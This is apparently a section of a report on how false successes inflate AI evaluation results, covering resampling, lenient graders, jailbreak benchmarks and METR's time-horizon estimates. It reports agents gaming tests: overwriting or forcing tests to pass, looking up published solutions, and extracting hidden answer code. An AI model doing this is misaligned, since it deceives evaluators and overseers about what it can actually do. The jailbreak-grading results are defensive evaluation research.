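The pattern was already known from programming. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave language models at least 200 attempts at each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They accepted the first program that passed the original tests, then checked whether it was correct with a much larger set of tests. Accepted programs were wrong more often when more attempts were allowed, because the tasks left unsolved after a few attempts were the hard ones, and on those a program that passed the original tests was more likely to be wrong.

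Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though the score deducted nothing for extra attempts. Some weaker models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this limit. Suppose the checker accepts every correct output, and someone picks at random among the accepted outputs from N attempts. Each attempt is accepted with probability s = p + f(1 − p), and the chance of ending up with a correct output is

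(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

With p = 0.5% and f = 1%, this probability is 26% after 100 attempts and never rises above 33%. The cap applies to attackers who can't recognize a real success.

Iyengar also found that a wrong program from a strong model is more likely to pass HumanEval's original tests than one from a weak model. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o, so an f measured on last year's model may be far too low for this year's. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a weak model's passing programs are more often wrong, because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, even though those it does write are closer to being right.

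### Where false successes come from

The grader may be too lenient. Iyengar analyzed data in which eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of math problems. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers.

Agents can also find the answer instead of working it out. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes how a US government testing center caught agents searching the internet for solutions to Cybench, the hacking benchmark. A later audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues read 464 successful Cybench runs and found that in 16 of them (3.4%), the agent had either looked up published solutions or overwritten the tests.

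An agent can satisfy the checker without doing the task by overwriting the tests. Researchers at Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making every test report a pass. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, plants opportunities for such shortcuts and records which agents take them. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. An ordinary test may offer fewer opportunities to cheat, so these rates aren't estimates of f in such a test, and a low rate doesn't show that an agent never cheats. For software tasks, *CheatBench* counts a task as cheated if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt, so more attempts can raise the measured cheating rate but can't lower it.

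Other false successes come from unintended routes through the test environment. An agent that is supposed to break into a server might instead find a flaw in the testing software and read the answer there. This may take skill, but not the skill being tested. Some unplanned routes are legitimate, like those agents found around the milestones in the screening experiments. Evaluators need a written rule for deciding which routes are legitimate.

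The formula for false successes assumes that errors are independent across trials, but many come from flaws in particular tasks. If 1% of tasks have a broken test that passes everything and the rest have perfect tests, the false at-least-once rate stays at 1% however many trials the evaluator runs. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect they observed. Errors from a leaked solution are only partly tied to the task, because an agent may search for the solution on some trials but not others.

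### Attempts and graders in jailbreak tests

A *jailbreak* is an attempt to get a model to give help it should refuse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much jailbreak test results depend on the grader and the number of attempts. In one experiment, Llama 2-7B, a small open model, received 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each. A request counted as a success if any of its 100 replies passed.

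They used three graders. The first passed any reply that contained no phrases from a list of refusals. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, with written scoring instructions.

| Grader | One reply per request | Any of 100 replies |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | – | about 42% |

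Some replies that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. Even a low error rate in the phrase list could produce a score of 100%. If it wrongly passed 5% of replies, 100 attempts would give at least one false success on 99.4% of requests. If the human reader was right and Qwen3-30B missed no real success, wrongly passing about one reply in 700 would be enough to explain the gap between them.

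The reader judged subjectively, so the 42% is only a rough estimate. But it suggests that asking repeatedly also produced real successes from a model that had refused every request when asked once.

The number of attempts also changed rankings. On another small model, Vicuna-7B, one jailbreak method scored 64% with up to 25 replies per request, while a second scored 32% with one reply. When Nguyen and colleagues limited each method to five replies per request, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. The change also cut the first method's separate searches from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

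Changing the grader had an even larger effect on one of the eight methods. Across three models, that method ranked first with 96.0% under the phrase list and last with 2.7% under Qwen3-30B. The researchers reviewed 50 replies and found that in 31 of them the model had only restated the request. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment once and did not validate the Qwen3-30B grader, so they make no claims of statistical significance.

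### One model with three time horizons

False successes can also distort measures that don't use the at-least-once criterion. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced one such measure, the *time horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses to summarize a model's ability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A time horizon of ten hours means that the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though the model may finish much faster.

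In June 2026, METR (2026) reported its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

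| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. All three depend on how well METR detected the cheating. The second interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The third figure is far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably.

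METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This gives a model no credit for work it didn't do, but may underestimate a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says their review changed none of its conclusions.

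Rerunning the tasks with clearer instructions might settle some of the doubtful cases, since METR believes that wording affects how often a model cheats. A CheatBench researcher told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. The evaluator would have to rerun every task with the new prompt, including those where the model had not cheated.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Human scoring leaves no automatic checker to exploit, but it takes researchers' time.

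### Checking the successes

Many false successes disappear if the grader checks the final state of the environment, as in the flight-booking example. In a hacking test, it can check whether the agent controls the server, since the agent could have found a password on a website. It can also check that the agent didn't alter the tests or the grading software. Somebody has to write these checks for every task, and a strict check may reject a valid solution that its designer didn't expect.

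When there are many trials, a stricter check is often worthwhile even if it rejects some real successes. Suppose a new check lowers f from 1% to 0.1% but also rejects half of the real successes. For an agent with p = 0.5%, the false share of recorded successes falls from 67% to 28%. The chance of recording a real success in 100 trials also falls, from 39% to 22%, but doubling the number of trials restores it. An agent limited to one trial can't make up for a rejected success this way. When Iyengar applied a model-based check to one attempted repair per software bug, the share of bugs solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1% because the check rejected correct repairs.

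Another remedy is to replay the successful output, such as a program or an attack script, in a fresh copy of the environment. If each false success came from a random fault with a 1% chance of recurring, one replay reduces their share in the same example from 67% to 2%. But a wrong program that passes a weak test will pass it again. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes checking one answer repeatedly from drawing new answers, and warns that repeated agreement by a model judge doesn't establish that the judge is sound.

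Iyengar found that on MATH-500, taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Evaluators can find out whether extra judgments reduce false acceptances in their own setting by testing the judges on answers already known to be right or wrong.

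Reading the trace of every successful run catches leaked answers and shortcuts that a replay would miss. This is manageable when successes are rare, as in the example with 1,000 trials, which has only 15 successful traces. An evaluator who only needs to confirm that an agent can do a task at least once can stop reading at the first genuine success. Correcting a mean success rate requires reading all the successful traces or a random sample of them. It also requires checking some failed runs, because graders also mark some successful runs as failures.

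Language models can do some of the reading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating. But such reviews can miss a lot. On the hardest problems studied by Rao and colleagues, human experts rejected 49% of the accepted answers, while two model judges rejected only 24% and 13%.

Rarer capabilities need more accurate checks. To keep false successes below a tenth of all successes, f has to be less than about p/9, or 0.056% when p = 0.5%. Showing that a grader is that accurate would take about 5,400 known failures with no false passes. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery with AI, similarly finds that reducing false positives takes more checking effort where real discoveries are hardest to make. When checking takes much more effort than generating candidates, it limits the whole search.

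Running the agent again answers a different question from replaying its output. A replay tests whether the output works again, while fresh trials, which evaluators need anyway after a screen, test whether the agent can produce another success. The two can disagree:

| First recorded success | Replay of the output | Fresh trials of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random grading fault | Usually fails | Usually fail |
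| Wrong output that the grader always accepts | Passes | May pass again |
| Leaked answer | Passes | Often pass while the leak remains |
| Genuine success with p = 0.5% | Passes | Usually fail |

Evaluators who relied on fresh trials alone would dismiss the genuine rare success and might accept the leaked answer. An agent with a success probability of p = 0.5% fails 20 fresh trials in a row 90% of the time, yet an attack script from its one success may work every time someone runs it. Evaluators can test a suspected leak by removing the leaked answer and running the agent again.
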